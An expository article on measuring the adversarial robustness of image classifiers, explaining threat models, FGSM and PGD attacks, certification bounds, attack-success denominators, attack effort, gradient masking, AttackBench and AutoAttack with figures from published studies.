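# Comparing the adversarial robustness of image classifiers: attack strength, dataset choice and custom datasets

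## What robust accuracy is and what a published score contains

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "deer". Nearly all the classifiers in this field are neural networks. Researchers first grade them by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is a separate property, which is whether the labels stay correct when someone alters the pictures slightly to cause mistakes. Researchers usually measure it by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes.

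The network takes an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. It computes one score per class from this list, written x. These scores, f₁(x) to f_C(x) for C classes, are called logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The prediction is therefore wrong if even one wrong class has a larger logit than the right class.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, while a person would still give it the original label. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda", then labelled it "gibbon" after the researchers shifted its pixel values by the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a person.

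Most published scores come from four public datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Numbers per image | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
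| ImageNet-1k | colour photographs | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 at that crop | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |

The 50,000 ImageNet images in the last column are officially a validation set, which researchers use for testing.

### The threat model

"Slightly" and "on purpose" are too vague to test. A threat model makes them exact by specifying what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these three parts.

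An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the classifier must give the specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. An untargeted attacker can still steer the search towards one wrong class after another, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that any misclassification found along the way counts as a success.

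A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel affects each logit. A black-box attacker has less. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) separate three black-box cases: the attacker trains a substitute model on the same data and reuses the adversarial examples that fool it, queries the real model and sees its output probabilities, or sees only the predicted label. Papers have used "white-box" and "black-box" for slightly different threat models, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out, so readers can tell little about a test from the term "black-box" alone. Benchmarks usually use white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues defend this choice with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system must stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works.

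The last part, what the attacker may do, is nearly always a limit on the length of the change. Write δ for the list of amounts added to the pixel values. The two common ways of measuring its length are

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δⱼ|, and ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²),

where d is the count of numbers in the image. The perturbation size ε is the largest length allowed. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, all of them at once. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5, also common there, works more like a sum that the attacker can spread or concentrate: about 2.3 steps on each of the 3,072 values, or half the full range on a single value and nothing elsewhere. MNIST tests use much larger limits, such as an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, because its pixels are close to pure ink or pure paper and people can still read the digit.

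Researchers don't expect real attackers to obey such limits. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model highly limited, but defend it because it is precise enough to test and because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. A model that withstands the small changes may still fail against realistic ones.

### Robust accuracy, and two attacks that estimate it

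With N test images x₁ to x_N and true labels y₁ to y_N, robust accuracy at perturbation size ε is

RA(ε) = (1/N) × the number of images i for which the largest logit of f(xᵢ + δ) belongs to yᵢ **for every** δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where xᵢ + δ must also be a valid image, with all values between 0 and 1. Making no change is one of the permitted options, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. An equivalent reading, which Scionis and colleagues use, starts from the distance between each image and its nearest misclassified neighbour; robust accuracy is the share of images for which that distance is greater than ε.

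The difficulty is in the words "for every". Nobody can try all the permitted changes, so testers search for a bad one. The search needs a quantity to push upwards, and the standard choice is the loss that training pushes down, the cross-entropy

L = log(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ − f_y)), summed over the wrong classes i,

which grows as wrong logits gain on the right one.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. Their reasoning began with a linear model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each of n values may move by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every value by the full ε in the direction that its weight favours, and the score then shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n although no pixel moves further than before. Many invisible changes add up. A neural network isn't linear,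 but close to a given image its gradient (the rate at which the loss responds to each pixel value) can stand in for the weights. So the attacker computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, and takes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version of FGSM, in which the attacker replaces the true label y with the target class and subtracts the step instead of adding it. A single FGSM step at ε = 0.25 made a network trained on MNIST misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

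Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects its direction after each. In the ℓ∞ case:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel value by a small step α according to its sign.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range 0 to 1. This is the projection.
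4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times. Then, if computing time allows, restart from another random point and keep whichever attempt succeeds.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran FGSM and PGD against one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. The network and the permitted changes to the images stayed the same, so accuracy fell across the attacks because the search for adversarial changes improved. The network's robust accuracy at this ε is therefore at most 45.8%.

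The same two attacks are also used for defence. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks each batch of training images using the network's current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Formally, the aim is to find the weights that minimise the highest loss any permitted change can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that for large ε such networks had no resistance to PGD, and trained with PGD instead. Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training because every update needs a fresh attack. It also usually gives lower clean accuracy than ordinary training, with which the CIFAR-10 architecture used by Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple classification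 task in which some loss of clean accuracy is provably unavoidable, but also reports that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there was very little training data.

### Why an attack gives a ceiling and a certificate a floor

When an attack finds an adversarial example, it proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image. When it finds none, either none exists or the search was too weak, and the score is the same in both cases. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues cite an extreme case, an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel value by just over 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, from which no classifier could recover a label. The 70% score therefore reflects FGSM's failure to find adversarial examples that existed.

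Computing the exact value is possible in principle but hard for most networks, because they consist of units (ReLUs) that pass a positive input on unchanged and output zero otherwise. Each unit is thus either on or off, and the number of on-off patterns doubles with every unit that the permitted changes can switch. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no method can do it in polynomial time for all such networks unless P = NP. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest adversarial change in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units.

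Certification remains feasible. It proves that no permitted change to a particular image alters its label. Interval bound propagation, a technique that takes little compute, replaces each pixel value with the range from ε below it to ε above it and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lower bound on the true class's logit exceeds the upper bound on every other class's logit, the image is certified. But the ranges widen at each layer beyond what any real image could produce, so many robust images are not certified. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

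For small networks all three numbers are available. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the question into an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable for each unit that the permitted changes could switch, and solved it for every MNIST test image. One of their networks, at the very large ε of 0.4, gives these figures:

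| Measure | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.87% |
| Accuracy under PGD (upper bound) | 60.78% |
| Exact robust accuracy | 51.02% |
| Certified by an earlier method (lower bound) | 37.51% |

PGD missed adversarial examples for nearly one image in ten. At ε = 0.1, with a network of the same design trained for that perturbation size, it missed them for only 0.27% of images, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct for the gap.

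Certificates depend heavily on how the network was trained, and this can reverse a ranking. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares an adversarially trained network with one trained to be easy to certify, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, the first network had 41.99% accuracy and the second 36.69%. Certified accuracy was roughly zero for the first and 35.84% for the second. The zero comes from only ten images, and the verifier reached no result on any of them within 1,000 seconds per image, so it reflects the verifier's limits at least as much as any weakness in the network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust models, omits certificates and reports only upper bounds, on the ground that these are usually much closer to the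 true robust accuracy.

### Attack success rate and its two denominators

Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and 40 of them remain correct under attack. Clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 40%. The attack changed the result on 40 of the 80 images that the model had labeled correctly, so its success rate is 50%. If every wrong answer under attack counts as a success, including the 20 images that the model had already labeled incorrectly, the rate is 60%.

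For a model with clean accuracy c and robust accuracy r, the first rate is 1 − r/c and the second is 1 − r. The choice of rate can change which model looks more robust. An attack on a second model with 50% clean and 30% robust accuracy has a success rate of 40% by the first count and 70% by the second, so this model looks more robust than the one above by the first count but less robust by the second.

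Papers differ on which images to divide by. Dong and colleagues divide by the correctly classified images for untargeted attacks and by all images for targeted ones. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides the number of successfully altered images by all images and treats the result as the complement of robust accuracy, which is correct only if images misclassified before the attack count as successes. If they don't, the model in the example scores 40%, a third figure for the same experiment. Denominators also vary outside image classification. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), accuracy under attack covers only inputs that the detector had classified correctly, while certified accuracy covers all inputs. The authors note the difference, yet interpret a gap of up to 30 points between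 the two as a sign that the certificate is conservative. Some of that gap may be due solely to the change of denominator.

If a paper reports both the clean accuracy c on a set of images and the attack success rate over the correctly classified images in that set, the robust accuracy on the set is r = c × (1 − rate).

### What a published score presupposes

The leading CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.58%. Spelled out, that number belongs to a combination of seven things:

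- the model, a WideResNet-70-16 with one particular set of weights
- the training data, which included images from outside CIFAR-10
- the label set, CIFAR-10's ten classes
- the images attacked, its 10,000 test images
- the norm, ℓ∞
- the perturbation size, 8/255
- the attack, AutoAttack.

The third-place entry had 64.64%. It matched on the last five items, but it used a different network, a WideResNet-106-16, and was trained without outside images. The 1.94-point gap therefore can't be attributed to the network alone or the data alone. Two scores can be used to compare models only if the other items match or somebody has measured the effect of the mismatch. A score on ten hand-picked ImageNet classes differs from the published ImageNet score in both label set and images, regardless of the attack used.

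## Attack effort: how steps, restarts and software change the score

Attack effort is the computation an attack uses to search within the allowed changes, including its steps, restarts and queries to the model. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues got different scores against PGD with seven steps and PGD with twenty, even though the perturbation size was the same. Attack effort is easy to confuse with perturbation size because the literature calls both "budget". *Keep It Real* (2025), a test of defences that compress images before classifying them, uses "attack budget" for the perturbation size, ε. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "budget" for the number of steps and restarts. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses both "perturbation budget" and "query budget".

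A larger ε allows changes that a smaller one forbids, so the true robust accuracy can fall. More attack effort doesn't change the true robust accuracy and can only bring the measured accuracy down towards it. If "a larger budget" means a larger ε, a 20-point loss reflects the model's lower robustness at that ε, but if it means more effort, the earlier score was at least 20 points too high.

### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

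A search that takes T steps of length α can travel a distance of at most T × α. With α = ε/10, ten steps are just enough to get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region. They are too few if the search starts at a random point near one edge and the adversarial example is near the opposite edge, which may be almost 2ε away. The path also usually bends because the gradient changes from point to point, so the search needs more steps than the straight-line distance suggests.

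Large steps cover distance faster, but they can jump back and forth over a small region of misclassified images without landing in it. The original PGD uses a fixed step size. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes Auto-PGD (APGD) as starting with large steps, halving them at checkpoints, and resuming each time from the best point found so far. None of the attacks that Cinà and colleagues ranked first uses a fixed step size.

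The best attack settings vary by model and by image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and the necessary number of steps differ substantially between defences. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) calls it unreasonable to give every image the same number of iterations. Its attack uses fewer iterations on images that look very hard to attack, so that it succeeds on more of the others.

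Restarts help because PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and stays there, while another starting point may lead to a higher peak. Extra restarts can lower the score but never raise it. For one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), they mattered far more than extra steps. The model had 57.4% accuracy under the paper's usual attack and 57.2% under an attack with 100 steps. Marius Mosbach, an outside tester, then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%. He attacked only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so his figure has a sampling error of roughly three points either way. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

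The loss function determines which direction counts as uphill. For the cross-entropy, the rate at which the loss grows with a wrong logit fᵢ is

∂L/∂fᵢ = exp(fᵢ − f_y) / (1 + Σ exp(fⱼ − f_y)) = pᵢ, summed over the wrong classes j,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i. A model that is very sure of the right answer gives every wrong class a probability near zero, and the gradient all but vanishes. An attack can avoid this by pushing up the plain difference between the largest wrong logit and the right one. That difference responds just as strongly to the two logits however confident the model is.

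### Gradient masking

When the probabilities of the wrong classes are small enough, the computer rounds them to exactly zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so PGD does not move the image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two of its networks for voting data. These networks had two classes and often gave one of them a probability of exactly 1. The paper traced the problem to the number formats that PyTorch uses on Nvidia's chips, and overcame it with a modified loss built from differences between logits. Another symptom appeared in a third network, whose accuracy under APGD did not fall steadily as ε grew. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because a larger ε permits every change that a smaller one does.

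These are cases of gradient masking, where a property of the model makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The gradient may be zero, or it may point in a useless direction. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak adversarial training can teach a network to have misleading gradients around its training images, which lets it withstand FGSM almost perfectly. *Keep It Real* tested whether the gradient was useful in attacking a defence built on a compression model called Hyperprior, by replacing that model's gradient with random noise. The results were comparable, so the real gradient had guided the attack little better than noise, and much of the defence's apparent robustness came from masking.

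A more general test is to attack without gradients. Some attacks estimate the slope by querying the model at many nearby points. Others, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the predicted label and move along the border between two classes. Both kinds have less information than a white-box attack and should do worse. Carlini and colleagues regard their success on images where the gradient-based attack failed as strong evidence of masking, and advise checking image by image because averages can hide it. They also recommend trying adversarial examples made on a similar, undefended model, which need no gradient from the defended one. However, in 2019 models with a random component regularly defeated gradient-free attacks.

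### "Every model faced the same attack"

Many comparisons rely on the argument that testing every model with the same attack and settings makes the ranking fair. Even if the attack misses some adversarial examples, according to this argument, it inflates all the scores equally.

To see what this assumes, write r for a model's true robust accuracy and g for the attack's shortfall, the share of images that have an adversarial example which the attack misses. The measured score is r + g, and the measured difference between models A and B is

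(r_A − r_B) + (g_A − g_B).

Ranking models by their scores under the same attack assumes that the attack falls about equally short of the worst case on each one. The ranking of two models is still right if their shortfalls differ by less than their true scores do. Identical settings do not guarantee this, because the shortfall also depends on the model. An attack may find the worst case in ten steps on a flat loss surface but need several hundred on an irregular one.

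Running the same attack on every model shows which models resist *that attack*, but it does not measure their robust accuracy. The comparison may be what someone wants to know if they expect attackers with little computing power.

A well-known example from MNIST shows that testing every model with the same attack can still give an unfair comparison. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compares a new attack, FAB, with PGD and others on several models, and finds that PGD fails on one of them, an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. The paper recalculates its averages without that network to show that FAB's lead does not depend on it. Ranking this network against others by accuracy under PGD would overstate its robustness. This network may be an exception, so to find out how common the problem is, researchers have to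 run a weak and a strong version of one attack on many models.

### Forty-two encoders at ten steps and at two hundred

Huang and colleagues did this with 42 pretrained vision encoders, the parts of networks that turn an image into a list of features. The pool included older convolutional networks such as ResNet, transformers such as ViT and Swin, and encoders trained without labels (DINO) or on images with captions (CLIP). The researchers kept each encoder's weights fixed and trained a linear head on top, a single layer that computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features. They used the classes of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested every encoder on the same 994 images.

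The ℓ2 perturbation size was 0.25, which is about a sixth of one 8-bit step per value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image. The researchers chose such a small size because ordinary encoders, which have had no adversarial training, fail almost completely at larger ones, leaving nothing to compare.

Both attacks used PGD with five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, so each ran ten searches per image. The short attack took 10 steps per search and the long one took 200. The longer attack raised computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, which explains why broad comparisons tend to use few steps. Huang and colleagues mention a large published comparison of encoders that used 20 steps.

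Their survival rate covers only the images that the encoder classified correctly before the attack (851 to 975 of the 994). Robust accuracy is therefore lower, at 0.86 to 0.98 times the survival rate. An image counts as surviving if its true class still has a larger logit than the class that came second on the clean image, even if a third class now has a larger logit than both.

Increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps cut ViT-B/16's survival rate from 60.1% to 8.4%, so the ten-step result overestimated survival by at least 50 points. The same change lowered DINO ViT-S/16's survival rate by only 2.0 points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points.

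One might hope that encoders with high scores under the short attack would at least be the safer ones. They weren't. The rank correlation between survival under the short attack and the later loss was −0.006. (A rank correlation, here Spearman's, is 1 if two orderings agree fully, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated.)

The unusual definition of survival isn't responsible for this. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with APGD on the cross-entropy loss, counting any wrong label as a failure, and the rank correlation was again close to zero, at +0.061. They give individual figures for eleven encoders. Six of them show how the order changed:

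| Encoder | Survival, 10 steps | Survival, 100 steps | Rank among the eleven, 10 steps | Rank, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 81.6% | 80.5% | 1 | 1 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 74.0% | 55.7% | 2 | 3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 60.7% | 58.0% | 3 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 55.5% | 28.0% | 5 | 8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.4% | 22.1% | 7 | 9 |
| ResNet-18 | 39.8% | 38.1% | 9 | 5 |

ConvNeXt-S led ResNet-18 by almost 16 points when both faced the same ten-step attack, but trailed it by 10 points when the attack ran for a hundred steps.

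### Drift

The short attack does contain a warning, but in a quantity that the survival rate discards. For a correctly classified image, call the true class's logit minus the runner-up's logit the margin. Huang and colleagues use three numbers:

- L, the largest drop in the margin that any permitted change would cause if the margin were a linear function of the pixels. In the ℓ2 case this is ε times the length of the margin's gradient.
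- D₁, the drop that a single full-size step along that gradient really causes.
- D₁₀, the largest drop that the ten-step attack finds. The single step counts as one of its candidates, so D₁₀ is never below D₁.

Drift is then

ρ₁₀ = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L.

Drift measures how much the later steps gained over the first one, as a fraction of L. Suppose the margin is 3, L is 4, the single step reduces the margin by 2 and the ten-step search reduces it by 2.6. Drift is then (2.6 − 2)/4 = 0.15, and the image is still classified correctly, with a margin of 0.4. If the margin were exactly linear, the first step would be the best one and drift would be zero. High drift means changing direction helped the attack, and more steps might reduce the margin further.

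Encoders whose images had a higher median drift tended to lose more survival between 10 and 200 steps (rank correlation +0.811). The correlation was only +0.580 when the difference D₁₀ − D₁ was not divided by L.

Drift detects differences that survival misses because two encoders can lose the same amount of margin to the short attack in different ways. DINO ViT-S/16 and the transformer SwinV2-Tiny had nearly the same median ten-step drop relative to L. On DINO, the first step caused most of the drop. On SwinV2-Tiny, the first step fell far short of the linear prediction and the later steps made up the difference, so its median drift was 0.59 higher than DINO's. SwinV2-Tiny went on to lose 37.4 points more than DINO.

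Drift helps testers decide which encoders to run the long attack on. If a tester can run it on only 11 of the 42 encoders, choosing the 11 with the highest drift finds 11 of the 17 that lose 20 points or more. Choosing the 11 with the highest survival finds 5, about as many as a random draw would.

The correlation is reported to three decimals but is less precise than that, because the 42 encoders belong to only seven families and encoders in the same family behave alike. Resampling by family gave a 95% interval of +0.42 to +0.95. The correlation was +0.882 in a separate pool of 11 encoders and +0.819 in an ℓ∞ version of the test.

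For anyone working with a custom dataset, the appendix check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes matters most. Huang and colleagues trained new 1,000-way heads and repeated the short attack on all 42 encoders. The order by drift was almost the same as with 100 classes, with a rank correlation of +0.954. They ran the long attack on eight of the encoders, and drift again ranked the losses well, with a correlation of +0.905. The sizes of the losses changed much more. Seven of the eight encoders lost less than with 100 classes: ViT-B/16 lost 35.3 points instead of 51.7, ConvNeXt-T 15.2 instead of 30.5 and CLIP ViT-B/16 6.6 instead of 17.6. The test images also differed, so the number of classes may not be the only cause. Subtracting a loss measured on one label set therefore can't correct a short-attack score on another.

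The four adversarially trained models in the study, each paired with an ordinary encoder of the same architecture, did not collapse in the same way. None scored lower at 200 steps than at 10. But an ℓ2 size of 0.25 was a weak test for them, because their clean margins relative to L were larger than those of their ordinary counterparts by a median of between 4 and 39. At the sizes that benchmarks use, attack effort does matter for such models, as the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows. I expect the differences in shortfall to be smaller there than among ordinary encoders, though this study's results are not enough to establish that.

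### AttackBench: the same limit for every attack

Unlike the 42-encoder study, which varied the effort of one attack, Cinà and colleagues compared different attacks at a fixed level of effort. Their benchmark, AttackBench, covers 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, drawn from six public software libraries and the original authors' code. They tested the attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

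AttackBench compares attacks at an equal number of passes through the network rather than an equal number of steps, because some attacks query the model several times per step. It counts both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can make no further progress, and the benchmark keeps the smallest adversarial change found up to then. Attacks like PGD, which run at one fixed ε, have to divide their passes among ten values of ε to find the smallest that works.

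The resulting grade is called optimality. For each attack, the benchmark plots the share of images that remain correctly classified against ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy c and falls as ε grows. A good attack pulls it down early and leaves a small area A beneath it. For reference, the benchmark draws a second curve from the smallest change that *any* of the attacks found for each image, with area A*. If ε₀ is the size at which this reference curve reaches zero, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀, then

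optimality = (c·ε₀ − A) / (c·ε₀ − A*).

An attack's optimality is 1, or 100%, if it matches the best known result on every image, and 0 if it finds no adversarial example up to ε₀. The best known result comes only from the attacks tested, so an optimality of 100% would not prove that an attack had found the worst case.

Cinà and colleagues average optimality over models to rank attacks. For the "same attack" argument the separate figures are more telling, because they show how far one piece of code, with one set of settings and one limit, fell short on each model. These are the CIFAR-10 results for three attacks from the library AdvLib:

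| CIFAR-10 model | PGD, ℓ2 | FAB, ℓ∞ | APGD, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.5% | 97.7% | 97.9% |
| Trained for certification | 19.5% | 96.6% | 90.8% |
| Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | 75.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Defended by obscuring its gradients | 70.1% | 0.6% | 95.8% |
| Adversarially trained with extra data augmentation | 29.4% | 98.4% | 98.7% |

The assumption that an attack falls short by the same amount on every model fails badly for PGD in the ℓ2 norm, which would make the second and fifth models look too robust. FAB would measure every model fairly except the fourth, for which it would be useless because it fooled nearly every image but only with changes far larger than necessary. APGD's shortfalls are the most similar across the five models. Optimality averages over all perturbation sizes up to ε₀, so these figures do not show how many points each score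 would be off at, say, 8/255. They do suggest that the assumption becomes safer as the attack gets stronger, because small shortfalls cannot differ by much.

### One name, several programs

Two papers that both report "accuracy under APGD" may not have run the same attack. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ1 norm, the original APGD code had an average optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the library ART had about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to a default setting. ART restarts the attack five times, while the original runs it once. Under a fixed limit on passes, the restarts used up the passes before the search could reach smaller values of ε. Restarts can therefore weaken an attack unless they come with extra passes.

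On ImageNet, the original code's optimality was 36.2% in the ℓ2 norm and 39.1% in the ℓ∞ norm, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib's version. By default, the original used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's version used a loss based on differences between logits.

Attack software can also malfunction. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the TorchAttacks library's APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward pass, so it never searched for adversarial examples. Its reported success rate of 5.2% can only consist of images that the model had already misclassified. Cinà and colleagues ran that test in batches of 128 images. When they ran the images one at a time, the same library's APGD was among the best attacks on CIFAR-10. Their tables list the failed run's optimality as 66%, although by the formula it should be close to zero, so it is safer to check the success rate before trusting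 an optimality figure.

A tester who used the batched version without checking the pass count would have reported an undefended network as about 95% robust. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it. At a minimum, a comparison should use one implementation for all models and state the library and its version, the loss, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

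### Evidence of convergence

An attack has converged on a model when more effort of the same kind no longer lowers the score. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations, to confirm that doubling the iterations does not increase it, and to try several step sizes. In a comparison, every model needs its own plot. A flat curve for DINO ViT-S/16 would not have shown whether the attack had converged on ViT-B/16. For ViT-B/16, 200 steps were not quite enough, as survival fell from 8.2% to 5.9% in a run that Huang and colleagues extended to 500 steps.

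The doubling test should also cover restarts. The pretrained CIFAR-10 model that went from 57.4% to 57.2% with more steps would have passed a test of steps alone, but 1,000 restarts then lowered its score by about four more points.

It also helps to record the step at which the network misclassifies each image. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, logged every step of a 20-step PGD attack on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures. Most of the ordinary network's failures came at the first step, while those of one adversarially trained network were scattered across the attack. If many images are still failing in the last few steps, the attack stopped too early.

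Average loss curves are less informative. Durgule concluded that they do not reliably reflect robustness, because two adversarially trained networks had similar curves but robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24%. However, the curves came from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves would be expected. A loss curve that levels off is still worth showing because it suggests that the attack has converged.

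An attack can converge without finding the worst case. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports a 50-step PGD attack with 1,000 restarts on a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. The score levelled off as restarts accumulated, but it stayed above the score under AutoAttack. The PGD attack had converged by every test in the last few paragraphs, but it had still missed some adversarial examples. With a masked gradient, the plateau can be entirely misleading, because an attack that cannot move the input gives the same result however many steps it takes.

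*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* says that close relatives of PGD are unlikely to give results very different from PGD's. It recommends adding attacks with a substantially different strategy, such as one that starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original.

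## Standard attack suites, RobustBench and attacks made for one model

Testers who combine several different attacks have to choose them, tune them and decide when to stop, and two testers will rarely make the same choices. To remove those choices, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The tester supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε. Croce and Hein had found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could report inflated scores, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each defence.

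### The four attacks

The attacks run one after another, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

1. APGD-CE is Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It is untargeted and runs once, for 100 steps.
2. APGD-T is Auto-PGD on a targeted loss built from differences between logits. It runs 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
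3. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that turns the image into a given wrong class, and succeeds if that change is no larger than ε. It also runs 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that bring the image closer to misclassification, and stops after 5,000 queries.

An image that survives all four attacks has gone through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the same four, so the suite's components have not changed in six years.

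The first step of Auto-PGD has length 2ε. In a 100-step run, the attack checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. The timing of the checks depends on the planned length of the run. A 40-step run makes its first check after step 9, so it differs from the first 40 steps of a longer run.

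The second attack needed a new loss. Write f₍₁₎ ≥ f₍₂₎ ≥ f₍₃₎ ≥ … for the logits in descending order. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(f_y − the largest wrong logit) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎).

The DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the image is classified correctly and becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. Suppose the right class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 4. The DLR is then −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the DLR is still −1/3. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the DLR unchanged, because the constant cancels in each difference.

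The cross-entropy does depend on the scale. In the same example it falls from about 0.13 to exactly zero, and the same rounding that stopped PGD on the voting-data networks makes its gradient vanish. Scaling doesn't change the network's prediction for any image, so a defence can look robust to a cross-entropy attack only because its logits are large.

This happened with a CIFAR-10 network from the 2019 paper *Controlling Neural Level Sets*. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. APGD-CE lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, but APGD-T lowered it to 41.16%. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a constant, ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy became effective too.

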